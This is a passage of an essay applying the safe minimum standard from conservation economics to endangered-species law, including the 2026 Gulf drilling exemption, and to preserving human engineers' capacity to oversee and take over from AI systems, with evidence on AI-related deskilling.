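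A government can still approve a damaging project if there is no alternative and there are "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", which may be social or economic. It must then compensate for the damage, for instance by creating similar habitat nearby, so that the network as a whole stays intact. If the project would harm a site with a species or habitat that the directive gives priority, the government may rely only on human health, public safety or major environmental benefits, unless it first asks the European Commission for an opinion on another reason.

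Unlike the American law, which relies on a committee, the directive leaves the decision to each national government and does not require a comparison of total benefits. The phrase "overriding public interest" is closer to Bishop's wording because it describes how strong a reason must be to justify the loss. It can still cover many kinds of reasons. In 2000 the Commission accepted that Hamburg could fill in part of the Elbe estuary to expand an Airbus factory, although the estuary contained a rare plant with priority status.

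The Court took a stricter view in 2019, in a case about two old nuclear reactors at Doel in Belgium. It accepted that a secure electricity supply could be an overriding public interest. But it held that where a project would harm a priority species or habitat, a government could justify it on public security grounds only if the country faced a genuine and serious threat of its electricity being cut off.

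### The committee's first three cases

The American committee has decided four cases since 1978.

| Project | Year | Decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tellico Dam, Tennessee | 1979 | Refused | Congress exempted the dam itself |
| Grayrocks Dam, Wyoming | 1979 | Granted, with conditions | The owners completed the dam and paid for crane habitat |
| Timber sales, Oregon | 1992 | Granted for 13 of 44 sales | The government withdrew its request |
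| Oil and gas, Gulf of Mexico | 2026 | Granted for national security | Conservation groups sued |

The Tellico case had led Congress to create the committee, and most people expected an exemption for a dam so close to completion. The members unanimously refused it. Charles Schultze, President Carter's chief economist and a member of the committee, observed that the dam was not worth finishing even ignoring the money already spent on it. Stopping it would therefore have saved money, although the dispute had seemed to be a choice between a fish and $100 million.

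Later that year Congress exempted the dam anyway, through a clause that the dam's supporters added to a spending bill. The reservoir flooded the darter's habitat, but the fish survived. Biologists had moved some to another river and later found more populations elsewhere, and the government took the species off the list in 2022. Nobody knew in 1979 that the fish would survive, and Congress had no better reason to expect it than the committee had, though supporters of the dam could later say that the danger had been exaggerated.

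The committee considered the Grayrocks dam alongside Tellico. Grayrocks was to supply a power station with water from the Laramie River, which eventually reaches the Platte River in Nebraska, where endangered whooping cranes rest on migration. Before the committee met, the dam's owners had agreed with their opponents to limit how much water they took and to put $7.5 million into a trust for the cranes' habitat. The committee granted an exemption on those terms. This is the committee's most encouraging case, but the two sides had largely worked out the compromise themselves.

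In 1992 the federal Bureau of Land Management asked for permission to sell timber from 44 areas of Oregon forest where the northern spotted owl lived. The committee exempted 13 of the sales by five votes to two, the smallest majority the Act allows. Conservation groups alleged that the White House had privately pressured some members. In 1993 an appeals court ruled that such private contacts would be illegal and ordered a hearing to find out what had happened. The new Clinton administration then withdrew the request.

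The committee clearly did not approve every exemption it considered, but one refusal, one negotiated exemption and one abandoned exemption do little to define how much cost is too much. Congress's decision on Tellico also shows a limit of writing any exception into law, which is that the legislature can always make another.

### Rice's whale and the Gulf exemption

On 13 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth notified the committee's chairman that national security required an exemption for oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The committee met on 31 March, and all six federal officials voted in favour. Its order, published in the Federal Register as *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), covers all exploration, development and production under the federal offshore programme, for as long as those activities continue.

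This was the committee's third exemption, after its exemptions for Grayrocks and the Oregon timber sales, although some news reports called it the first. Brown reports that it was the first based on national security.

The species most at risk is Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf. Government biologists think that about 50 are left. In 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service found that the drilling programme was likely to harm several species of whales and sea turtles, as well as Gulf sturgeon, through oil spills, collisions with ships and other effects.

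Hegseth's argument concerned lawsuits. *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, explains that conservation groups were challenging the biologists' opinions on which the drilling permits depended. If a court cancelled those opinions, drilling might have to stop. Hegseth acknowledged that drilling had not stopped, but he wanted to remove the threat "rather than waiting to see if it materializes".

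The committee concluded that its ordinary tests did not apply, because the Act requires it to grant a national-security exemption "notwithstanding any other provision". It read this phrase as removing every other condition in the Act, so nobody had to show that there was no alternative, or that the benefits of drilling clearly outweighed those of a safer course. The committee also saw no need to order new measures to protect wildlife, although it said the existing ones must continue. The Harvard programme doubts whether anyone can still use the Act to enforce those measures, including the steps to keep ships from hitting the whales.

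The case for protecting the oil supply was serious. The United States was at war with Iran, petrol had passed $4 a gallon, and the Gulf produces almost 15% of the country's crude oil. If a court had stopped all that production, many people would have called the cost intolerable. The committee might have granted some exemption even under the ordinary tests.

Bishop's rule, though, would have required the committee to consider the cost of protecting the whale, which is much smaller than the value of the Gulf's oil. The existing measures mostly governed how companies operate, and the committee's order assumes that companies can keep following them. The exemption removed the risk of losing in court. A temporary exemption that applied only if a judge halted production might have dealt with that risk with less danger to the whales, but the committee did not have to consider narrower solutions like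 this.

Hegseth's reasoning also resembles the safe minimum standard, but with oil production as the thing to protect instead of the whale. He treated a possible loss as serious enough to prevent without estimating its probability. But the country could restart most of the wells after a stoppage, whereas the whale's extinction would be permanent. A rule based on irreversibility would give the whale priority unless even a temporary stoppage would cause intolerable harm.

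Conservation groups filed three cases against the exemption in the federal district court in Washington. They argue that the defence secretary's finding lacked a rational basis, that the committee skipped procedures the Act requires, and that it could not exempt such a broad range of future activities at once. The committee says that only the appeals courts for the Gulf region can review its decision. Its reading of "notwithstanding any other provision" is plausible, so the challenges to the finding's basis and the exemption's breadth may be stronger than the procedural one.

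In June, a federal judge in Maryland dismissed a separate lawsuit over the biologists' 2025 opinion because the exemption had made it pointless (Farah 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). The conservation groups said they would keep fighting the exemption itself in Washington. No court has decided whether the opinion underestimated the danger to the whales.

### The rule changes of July 2026

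The government also changed several regulations that implement the Act. First, the Department of the Interior (2026) withdrew the definition of "harm" used in the ban on taking endangered animals, saying it went beyond the text of the Act. That definition had included some destruction of habitat. Bittel (2026), writing for a conservation group in *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not*, objects that filling in a pond kills the last fish in it as surely as spearing them. The change probably matters most on private land where nobody needs a federal permit, because Section 7 still restricts federal projects that would damage critical habitat.

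Another rule affects threatened species, those not yet in immediate danger of extinction. Until August, most of them automatically received nearly the same protection as endangered species. Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026) explains that the Fish and Wildlife Service will now write a separate rule for each newly listed threatened species and must consider the economic effects of each rule. The Service intends to issue each rule when it lists the species, but it has not set a deadline.

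A separate rule for each species could suit it better than a general one, and the National Marine Fisheries Service has always worked this way. But under the change, a threatened species has no protection until officials justify it, whereas before it was protected unless somebody justified an exception. Ciriacy-Wantrup expected conservation to be cheapest at this early stage, before a species reached the critical zone.

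The third change turns the Service's power to exclude areas from critical habitat into a duty. If a company or landowner provides credible information about a meaningful cost, the Service must compare the benefits of excluding the area with those of including it. If excluding it has greater benefits, the Service must exclude it unless the species would then become extinct. The Service must also give weight to information from people with expertise or first-hand knowledge, unless other evidence rebuts it.

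Under the old approach, the Service could decide that uncertain costs did not justify giving up habitat, as it did for the polar bear. Under the new one, it has to answer a company's figures with evidence of its own. That evidence can still be biological, because the Act does not require the Service to express the benefits of habitat in dollars. But a company can often estimate the value of a lost drilling lease, while biologists may be unable to say how much one valley adds to a species' chances. The safe minimum standard's burden of proof was supposed to avoid this situation.

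Supporters believe the rule makes decisions clearer and more predictable. Critics told Stevenson (2026, *Trump admin gives economic interests more sway over wildlife protections*) that it would give developers "effective veto authority". Seven conservation groups sued in Hawaii on 30 July, arguing that Congress said the Service "may" leave areas out and that the Service cannot change this to "must" by regulation.

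The changes apply to future decisions and leave existing habitat designations in place. The changes may not last. According to *USFWS finalizes additional ESA reforms* (Fortozo, 2026), the government adopted a policy on excluding habitat in 2016, replaced it in 2020, withdrew the replacement in 2022 and reinstated it in 2026. The automatic protection for threatened species ended in 2019, returned in 2024 and has now ended again. An attempt in the House of Representatives to change the Act itself failed to win enough support for a vote in April.

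Ciriacy-Wantrup had found the same weakness in zoning, which landowners could get repealed when prices rose. If losses are permanent, periods of strict rules cannot make up for lenient ones. Someone may be able to clear a forest during four years of lenient rules, and forty years of strict rules would not bring it back.

### A late start

In the Department of the Interior's *Trump Administration Finalizes Endangered Species Act Regulation Reform* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum defended the changes by saying that nearly 97% of the species ever listed are still on the list. He thinks the Act should aim to get species off the list. Bittel answers that only 32 of about 1,700 listed species, or about 2%, have gone extinct.

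Both figures can be right. The number of extinctions matters more for a rule meant to prevent irreversible losses, but it doesn't show how many species the Act saved, because some would have survived without it. The Center for Biological Diversity estimates that the Act saved almost 300, according to National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026), including the California condor, whose chances Bishop had doubted in 1977. The Center is also one of the groups suing the government, and any such estimate depends on guesses about what would have happened without the Act.

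Burgum's figure points to a difference between the Act and the economists' rule. The government lists a species only when it is in danger of extinction or likely to be soon. By then it may have lost most of its habitat, and it can take decades to recover, if it recovers at all. The Act sets no minimum standard for species that are still common, though Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted governments to start with those.

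## Is "intolerable cost" too vague to guide a decision?

Bishop and Scott admit that many economists find the safe minimum standard confusing or unsatisfactory, because its supporters want a constraint but accept that it won't always bind. The charge of vagueness covers four problems. Officials may not know how much of a resource to keep. Nobody has named the cost that would justify losing it. Deciding whether a cost is intolerable may require the estimate of benefits that the rule's supporters hoped to avoid. And a cost that is small for a country as a whole may ruin the people who bear it.

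### How much to keep

Biologists sometimes estimate a minimum viable population, the smallest number of animals or plants that has a good chance of lasting. Some economists have treated this number as the safe minimum standard. Seidl and Tisdell draw on a 1993 paper by Hohl and Tisdell to explain why the number is rarely available. A small population can die out through chance births and deaths, inbreeding, bad seasons or a disaster such as a fire. Some of these risks are easy to calculate. If a bird species produces six chicks in a year, the chance that all six are the same sex is about 3%, and with sixty chicks it is practically zero. But most of the dangers differ from one population to the next, so biologists would have to study each population separately and would still have to guess about future fires and winters.

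Ciriacy-Wantrup expected this difficulty, so he wanted a safety margin and preferred rules about practices to rules about quantities. An official who can't say whether a frog needs 400 ponds or 900 can still forbid farmers from draining ponds in the breeding season. Computing a premium doesn't avoid the problem, since the analyst needs the same biological information to estimate the chance of extinction.

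Somebody still has to choose how large a safety margin to leave. Seidl and Tisdell describe work by Charles Perrings and David Pearce on damage that jumps at a threshold. Suppose each boat on a lake earns $10,000 a year and does $2,000 of damage to the fishery, until the 51st boat destroys it. Each of the first 50 boats adds $8,000, so an economist who maximises the net benefit would allow exactly 50. If the true limit is 45, the last five boats, which were expected to add $40,000 a year, destroy the fishery. An economist with reliable odds for where the threshold lies could calculate how far to stay from it. Perrings and Pearce conclude that without those odds, the margin is "essentially an ethical judgement".

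The best reply to this complaint is that people can act sensibly without knowing the exact minimum. But the less officials know about that minimum, the more they have to preserve, and the more often someone will argue that preserving it costs too much.

### No amount named

A government could call almost any cost of protecting nature tolerable or intolerable, depending on whether it wanted to stop a dam or build one. Toman acknowledged a similar problem with the whole approach in the magazine Resources in 1992, writing that his account gave "no actual guidance" on where to draw the line between protecting nature and trading it off against other goals.

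Courts can make a vague phrase predictable by applying it to many cases. A driver can't look up how much care counts as "reasonable", but judges have decided so many accident cases that a lawyer can usually predict the next one. "Intolerable cost" could acquire a meaning in the same way, but the American endangered-species committee has decided only four cases in almost fifty years, and in the most recent one it did not consider whether protection cost too much.

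A safe minimum standard would still be imprecise if it left out cost. American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set its main air-quality standards without considering cost. For many pollutants, only a ban on all emissions would eliminate the health risk, so officials have to choose a level above zero, and the law gives them little guidance on which one.

Bishop and Scott suggest a more modest use for the rule, as a "soft constraint" for estimating costs. Analysts assume that the species must survive, work out the cheapest way to save it, and tell the public what it would cost to spare later generations the uncertainty. This method produces a cost estimate even though the rule itself specifies no figure. The estimate is useful, particularly when the cost is small, as Bishop thought it was for the condor, but it doesn't help the public decide what to do when the cost is large.

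People who support the standard for different moral reasons may disagree about when to give it up, and Rolfe (1994) criticises Randall for writing as if they would all set the same limit. Suppose saving a fish would cost each family in a coastal town $3,000 out of an income of $60,000. Someone who believes in a duty to preserve species, limited only by what people need to live on, would call this tolerable because nobody would go hungry. Someone who goes by people's preferences would ask whether the families would rather keep the money, and someone who mainly wants to avoid disasters would ask how bad the loss of the fish could be.

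Rolfe is right, so the rule can't give the same answer in every country or decade. But replacing "intolerable cost" with a figure would only hide the disagreement, because whoever chose the figure would have to rely on one of these views.

### Does the rule collapse into benefit-cost analysis?

Rolfe's more serious objection is about what people do when they judge a cost too high. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so he can hear the sirens without steering onto the rocks. Randall had compared the safe minimum standard to those ropes, because a society that adopts it gives up the freedom to trade species for short-term gains.

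Rolfe asks why a society would want to bind itself to a strict rule. It may already know that extinctions are bad but doubt its own willpower. In that case it has compared the costs and benefits, and binding itself is the best way to get the result it wants. Or it may not know how bad an extinction would be, and want protection against surprises. But then a strict rule seems unwise, because the society couldn't act on anything it learned later.

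Rolfe also argues that the two methods tend to move together. The more a society cares about the future, the more willing it will be to adopt the standard, and the more its members will tell an analyst they would pay to keep species alive. The limit on cost depends on the same preferences, so Rolfe thinks people will find a cost tolerable roughly when it is lower than the benefit. In *Ulysses Revisited* (1995), he concludes that the standard may only be a signal to examine the costs and benefits more closely. According to Seidl and Tisdell, Tom Crowards took a similar view in 1998.

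Even then, the rule would have some use. Rolfe points out that a thorough benefit-cost analysis is expensive, and that analysts often do a narrower one that counts little beyond market prices. A simple rule may be a cheap substitute. The rule also makes it harder to approve one small loss after another until little is left.

Seidl and Tisdell object that both writers narrowed Ciriacy-Wantrup's idea, since he did not think an analyst could handle this kind of uncertainty by taking the most probable result and marking it down. In 1961 he proposed a standard for rivers that he called "fishy", which required enough dissolved oxygen to keep fish healthy. He said it avoided the hardest part of a benefit-cost analysis, putting a money value on cleaner water.

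That describes what Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted, but it doesn't quite answer Rolfe, because the 1952 version of the standard had no exception for cost. Once Bishop added one, somebody had to decide when it applied.

People can set a limit on cost by what they can bear instead of by what they expect to gain. Parents whose child is seriously ill may pay for treatment until they would have to sell the house. They need a rough idea of how serious the illness is, since they wouldn't spend nearly as much to treat a minor one. But they don't multiply the money value of a recovery by the chance that the treatment works.

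The grid operator could reason the same way. Suppose keeping enough engineers to run the grid by hand costs $6 million a year, and customers pay $3 billion a year for electricity. The engineers then add 0.2% to the average bill. The managers can see that this is bearable without knowing how likely the AI system is to have a serious flaw. If the engineers cost $600 million, or 20% of the bill, people would reasonably ask how much safety they were getting for it, and the managers would have to estimate the chance of a flaw to answer.

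Rolfe's objection is strongest when the cost is large but not ruinous. When the cost is clearly small, the rule gives an answer that doesn't depend on an estimate of the benefit. The argument that the two methods move together is also weakened by its assumption that people's preferences already cover what they might lose. People can't have preferences about losses they don't know are possible, just as nobody could value the yew tree for Taxol before the drug was known. Rolfe notes that the burden of proof would still differ between the two methods, and that difference may decide the case when there is little evidence either way.

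### Intolerable to whom?

The German economist Ulrich Hampicke thought that the question of intolerable cost was incomplete without saying who would find it intolerable. He made this argument, which Seidl and Tisdell summarise, about conservation in developing countries. Suppose a government protects a forest, and 200 poor families who used to clear a little of it each year lose $500 each. The total of $100,000 would be tiny in the national budget, but the families may be unable to feed their children. Hampicke argued that in many such cases a fairer distribution of wealth would make the cost bearable, and nobody would need to ask whether to give up the forest. On his view, what looks like a demand that the present generation sacrifice for later ones is really a demand for fairer distribution among people alive now.

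Hampicke also drew a diagram of the choice between conservation and other goods. A society can reach the standard by accepting that it will be worse off, but it may also do so by changing what people choose, for example through different prices, a different distribution of income or better education. In that second case, its members may be no less satisfied than before. This fits Ciriacy-Wantrup's view that the cost of conservation depends on institutions.

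The argument is a good criticism of governments that cite farmers' poverty while rich landowners keep most of the land. It is less helpful to an official who has to decide about the forest this year and cannot redistribute anything. If the redistribution never happens, the families bear the loss from protecting the forest.

The same problem arises in rich countries, for example when protecting fish in the Colorado and Virgin rivers takes irrigation water from farmers. Berrens returned to it in 1999 with Michael McKee and Michael Farmer, in a paper on how to include local effects in the standard. An official who looks only at the state may miss the ruin of a small town, but almost any cost may seem intolerable if only the town is considered. The most sensible approach is to look at both and ask whether the state could bear a cost that the town cannot.

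### A demanding procedure

In 1995, Randall and Farmer proposed making the exception hard to use. Bishop and Scott report that Randall and Farmer did not want biodiversity to override everything else, but thought that relaxing the standard should require "a serious and searching decision process". Many constitutions take the same approach to amendments, requiring a larger majority than for an ordinary law without listing which changes are allowed.

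A procedure like this prevents officials from giving up a species routinely. It makes them give reasons in public and gives opponents time to look for a cheaper way to protect the species. It also discourages weak applications. If an exemption takes two years and $5 million in studies and legal fees, a developer who stands to gain $1 million won't ask for one. A demanding procedure so sets a minimum price for an exemption, but whether a developer will pay it depends on the developer's profit, not on what society would lose.

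The people who run the procedure still have almost complete discretion over the result, and they can follow every step and approve a bad project. Much therefore depends on who they are. Farmer and Randall later discussed letting the affected communities set the standard through public discussion. Seidl and Tisdell find this promising but difficult, because people disagree about how much risk to take as well as about the facts, and often somebody has to impose the final choice on those who still object. Seidl and Tisdell also doubt that local people always make better decisions about nature, because the loss of a species may not visibly affect their daily lives.

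### Two tiers

A special procedure is useful only if people know when to use it. Toman and the philosopher Bryan Norton proposed sorting decisions into two tiers. Markets and ordinary economic policy would handle choices with modest or short-lived effects. Choices with large and irreversible effects would go to a public political process, which would consider a safe minimum standard. Seidl and Tisdell stress that decisions in the ordinary tier must not override the limits this process sets.

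Toman developed the idea in a paper reprinted in EPA's *Integrating The Environment And The Economy* (1995). He placed possible damage on a square, with expected cost along one side and irreversibility along the other. Ordinary benefit-cost analysis can handle the corner where damage is small and reversible. In the opposite corner, where damage is large and irreversible, anyone who wants to allow it has to meet a higher burden of proof. Toman drew a deliberately fuzzy line between the two. He expected ecologists to draw it so that irreversible damage got special treatment even when the cost looked low, and economists to give cost more weight. Some economists might give irreversible damage no special treatment at all.

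Sorting choices into tiers improves on a rule that treats every loss alike. It answers Rolfe's worry that almost any species or habitat is unique in some way, so the standard could protect things that hardly matter. But Toman says the framework doesn't imply a specific decision rule. Somebody has to decide which tier a choice belongs in, and that person may have more influence than anyone who takes part in the special procedure.

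The sorting is also easy to get wrong when a large loss happens in small steps. Everyone would see that a proposal to close the grid operator's control room needed special treatment. But if managers dropped the night shift and then the trainee programme, each step might look small and reversible enough for the ordinary tier, so someone has to consider their combined effect when sorting them.

### Gross disproportion

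Another way to make the exception less vague is to say how far costs must exceed benefits before it applies. In *Eco-Pragmatism* (1999), the law professor Daniel Farber proposed that governments remove significant environmental risks as far as they can without "costs grossly disproportionate to any benefit". Under this rule, a factory would have to install a filter that costs $12 million and prevents $10 million of harm, but not if the same filter cost $500 million.

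This gives officials something to compare the cost with, and it builds in a preference for safety. A government could make it more exact by setting a maximum ratio of cost to benefit, such as ten to one. Officials would still have to decide what to count as a benefit, and they often lack an estimate of its value. The two early valuations of a hectare of forest in western Ecuador were $21 and $9,177. If protecting a hectare cost $1,000, the cost would exceed a ten-to-one limit on the lower figure, at nearly 50 times the benefit, but fall well within it on the higher one, at about a ninth of the benefit.

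In *Environmental Costs, Benefits, and Values*, a review of Farber's book, Boudreaux calls this middle ground "crumbly at the edges". He doubts that it differs much from the opposite rule, under which a government would protect property and economic growth unless the environmental risk was excessive. He also notes that Farber did not expect his approach to change the result of every case. In 1970 a New York court let a cement company go on blasting near people's houses as long as it paid for the damage. Farber criticised the court for being neutral between the company and its neighbours, but accepted that a court that favoured the neighbours might have reached the same decision. Part of Farber's aim was to leave people more satisfied with how judges decide.

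The starting point matters more when the evidence is poor, as Farber's main example shows. In the early 1970s the Reserve Mining Company was dumping waste rock into Lake Superior. Government scientists then found asbestos fibres in the drinking water of Duluth, a city on the lake. People knew that breathing asbestos causes cancer, but nobody could establish whether drinking it does, or even how much the water contained. The company said that disposing of the rock another way would cost at least $200 million. Without a usable estimate of the benefit, nobody could show that this cost was grossly disproportionate. Under Farber's rule the dumping would have had to end, while under the opposite rule it could have continued, because nobody could show that the risk was excessive either.

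The trial judge ordered the company to stop at once. The appeals court agreed that safety came first but let the company phase out the dumping gradually. Delay is a good way to lower the cost when harm builds up slowly, but it wouldn't help a species down to its last few dozen members.

### Paying those who lose

Compensation changes who bears the cost. If taxpayers pay each of the 200 families $500 a year, protecting the forest no longer means less food for their children, and the country can easily afford the total of $100,000 a year. Compensation also makes officials more honest about the exception for intolerable cost, because they can't use the hardship of a few people as a reason to give up the forest if they have the money to relieve it.

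The government must still decide whom to pay and how much. The families can show what they used to earn from the cleared land, but a shopkeeper in the next village may have lost customers too, and landowners have a reason to exaggerate their losses. Money may be a poor substitute for work that a family has done for generations. And compensation can't help if the total cost is more than the country can bear.

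### Starting before the cost gets too high

The intolerable cost can also serve as what Farmer and Randall call a "trigger point", which determines when a society should start protecting a resource. A society that is willing to pay less has to start earlier.

Under Bishop's wording, a government can do nothing for decades and then say, perhaps truthfully, that saving the last few animals would cost too much. Making it state its limit in advance would remove that excuse, because a low limit would commit it to acting early, while the cost was still below the limit. The grid operator's managers could apply the same rule to the control room. If they would never pay to rebuild a whole team of engineers, they should start protecting the team while it needs only a few new trainees a year.

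Farmer and Randall make it harder to postpone deciding what cost is intolerable, but society still has to choose the amount, so critics still lack the definition they want. The approach also depends on a forecast of how quickly the cost will rise, and it comes too late for a species that is already rare.

### Procedures that officials can bypass

None of these repairs supplies a figure that is right for every case, so the rule relies heavily on a procedure. That is acceptable only if officials have to follow it. In the Gulf drilling exemption of 2026, a finding by the defence secretary let the committee skip its usual tests, which is a reason to doubt that they always will.

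People can get around a numerical threshold too. Legislators can change a figure in a law as easily as they can exempt a dam. If the law said that any cost above $10 million was intolerable, developers would hire consultants to produce estimates of $11 million, and a good procedure would be the best way to expose those estimates as inflated. But anyone can see when an official has ignored a number, and a judge can enforce it without deciding whether the project is a good idea. When officials have discretion, it is much harder to tell a bad decision from a merely unpopular one.

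A government that can't say how much cost is intolerable can probably still name an amount that is too small to count. Suppose a grid operator's managers want to close a control room whose engineers cost 0.2% of customers' bills. The regulator might announce that no cost below 1% of bills will ever justify closing the room, and that anything above this must go through a full public review. The managers then couldn't call the engineers' cost intolerable, and the regulator wouldn't have to pretend to know whether the right limit was 5% or 15%.

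It also matters who decides that a cost is intolerable. An exception is safer if the people who decide on it don't gain from using it. Ulysses could not free himself from the ropes, and he had ordered his sailors, whose ears he had plugged with wax, to tie him tighter if he begged. The grid operator's managers would save the wages by using the exception, so they are the wrong people to decide whether the wages are an intolerable cost.

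Emergencies make this harder, because a rule without exceptions could itself do great harm. Drafters of rules on human control of AI also have to decide how much to allow in an emergency. An exception does less damage if it expires after a few weeks and allows only reversible steps. In a blackout, for example, the operator could let the AI system act without waiting for an engineer's approval until power returned. Dismissing the engineers would not help end the blackout, so the emergency would not justify doing so without the usual review.

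## What would a safe minimum standard for human control of AI protect?

Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop wrote about safe minimum standards for soil, water and wildlife, and neither discussed human control of AI. Shu and Wei come closest to extending the rule to it. They want AI systems to have no authority over decisions that would be very costly to reverse, no direct control of critical resources such as weapons or energy supplies, and almost no freedom to expand their own powers without outside approval. They argue that people can enforce these limits without proving that an AI system is always right, much as a government can protect a species without working out what it is worth. The first two limits have no exception for cost, so they are closer to Ciriacy-Wantrup's 1952 version of the rule than to Bishop's.

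But limits on authority protect only part of what people could lose. An engineer may be the only person allowed to approve a shutdown and still not know whether the shutdown is sensible.

### Control as a resource

A standard for AI would have to protect people's practical ability to notice an AI system's errors, overrule it, replace it and do the task without it. An organisation can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. The grid operator's engineers might see that the system had misjudged a storm but have no way to override it, or they might be able to switch it off but not know how to run the grid themselves.

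Noticing errors matters even when they are rare, because small risks add up when a system makes many decisions, as Shu and Wei point out. A system that makes 100,000 decisions a year, each with an independent one in 100,000 chance of causing a permanent loss, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one that year.

People can safely lose many other skills, such as shoeing a horse, which hardly anyone can do now. AI also gives people abilities they never had. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described using AI to do work that had been beyond their reach. A developer who couldn't write a phone app before AI loses nothing if they still can't write one without it. So a standard makes sense only for tasks where a failure could do lasting harm and people couldn't relearn the work in time.

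The operator could also buy a second AI system from another supplier, which would probably cost less than a team of engineers. That would help if the first supplier went bankrupt. It would help less if the two systems shared a flaw because they had learned from similar data, and somebody would still have to notice that the first one had gone wrong.

### The critical zone in a control room

The cost of returning to human control depends on what the operator has already given up. The table shows how it might rise.

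| What the operator has lost | What it would take to get it back |
|---|---|
| Practice, because engineers rarely touch the controls | A few weeks of drills |
| New recruits, because it no longer hires trainees | Several years of training, while experienced engineers can still teach |
| Working manual procedures, because nobody updates them as the grid changes | Rewriting and testing them, with people who know both the old methods and the present grid |
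| Equipment that people can operate | Rebuilding part of the grid |

The critical zone probably begins when the last engineers who could teach the job are close to retirement. Until then, the operator can reverse each loss at a cost it would be willing to pay. After that, reversing the same losses costs much more because the operator has to find teachers as well as students.

A safe minimum standard would need to cover equipment as well as skill, though equipment is easy to overlook. Once the AI system runs the grid, the operator might connect a million home batteries and switch them on and off every few seconds to balance supply and demand. This could make electricity cheaper, but even forty engineers in perfect practice couldn't run such a grid by hand, so the operator would need to keep a simpler way of running it that people could manage.

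### A standard made of practices

Nobody can measure control in tonnes, so Ciriacy-Wantrup's preference for rules about practices and conditions suits it well. A standard for the grid operator might require it to:

- keep enough trained engineers on every shift to take over from the AI system;
- have them run the grid by hand for one day a month, and practise restoring power after a simulated blackout;
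- hire at least as many trainees each year as it expects to lose through retirement;
- buy no essential equipment without a manual mode.

The standard would also need a way to check whether these practices worked, such as an unannounced test in which the engineers had to take over within ten minutes.

Aviation already has something similar. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends more manual flying during quiet parts of a flight. The paper also simulates how much practice people would need to stay capable alongside a very good AI system, on a scale from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability). In the simulation, people with no required practice ended up at 0.16, while those who did a fifth of their tasks without AI ended up at 0.31.

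Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, which is correct but makes the policy sound better than it is, because people would still have less than a third of full capability. In the simulation, capability reached 0.5, the level Park and colleagues treat as resilient, only when people did two fifths of their tasks without AI. If the simulation is roughly right, one drill a month would be far too little. But it models people who otherwise hand over most of their work to AI, and engineers who check the system's decisions every day may need fewer drills.

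### Evidence that skills erode

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021 and used it only on some days. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

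The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But they compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between autumn and winter. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects other published objections, including that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Critics also find it difficult to reconcile a real loss of skill with the number of advanced adenomas per examination, which hardly changed. That result would fit a milder explanation, that doctors had got used to the AI's prompts and looked less carefully for small growths.

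*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
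|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped.

This is encouraging, but it's a weak test of the effects of long dependence. The experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on how doctors reason, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

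There is better evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a programming tool they had not used before. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. All then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most to supervise an AI system.

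The developers' scores varied widely with how they used AI. Those who asked for explanations or kept thinking about the problem averaged between 65% and 86%, depending on their approach. Those who let the AI do most of the work averaged between 24% and 39%. But the developers chose their own approach, and the more motivated ones may have learned more anyway.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in experiments with 1,222 people. In one experiment, people practised fractions with or without AI, then solved three problems alone. Those who had used AI got 71% right, compared with 77% for those who hadn't. People who had mostly asked the AI for answers got 65%, while those who had asked for hints got 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026)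 also found that, on logic puzzles, how much people reasoned independently mattered more than how often they asked for help.

These experiments lasted only minutes, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results do not establish a lasting loss of skill. There is also some evidence against a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies.

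So the operator has good reason to worry about trainees who learn the job with the AI system's answers in front of them, and could have them write down their own decisions before seeing the system's. The evidence that experienced engineers would forget how to run the grid is much weaker.

### Would control recover?

The safe minimum standard applies to resources that renew themselves unless people deplete them too far. Individual skills seem to fit this description. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, describes lost skills as fairly simple to recover in principle, by bringing back the practice that AI displaced. For example, someone who hasn't driven for ten years needs only a few lessons.

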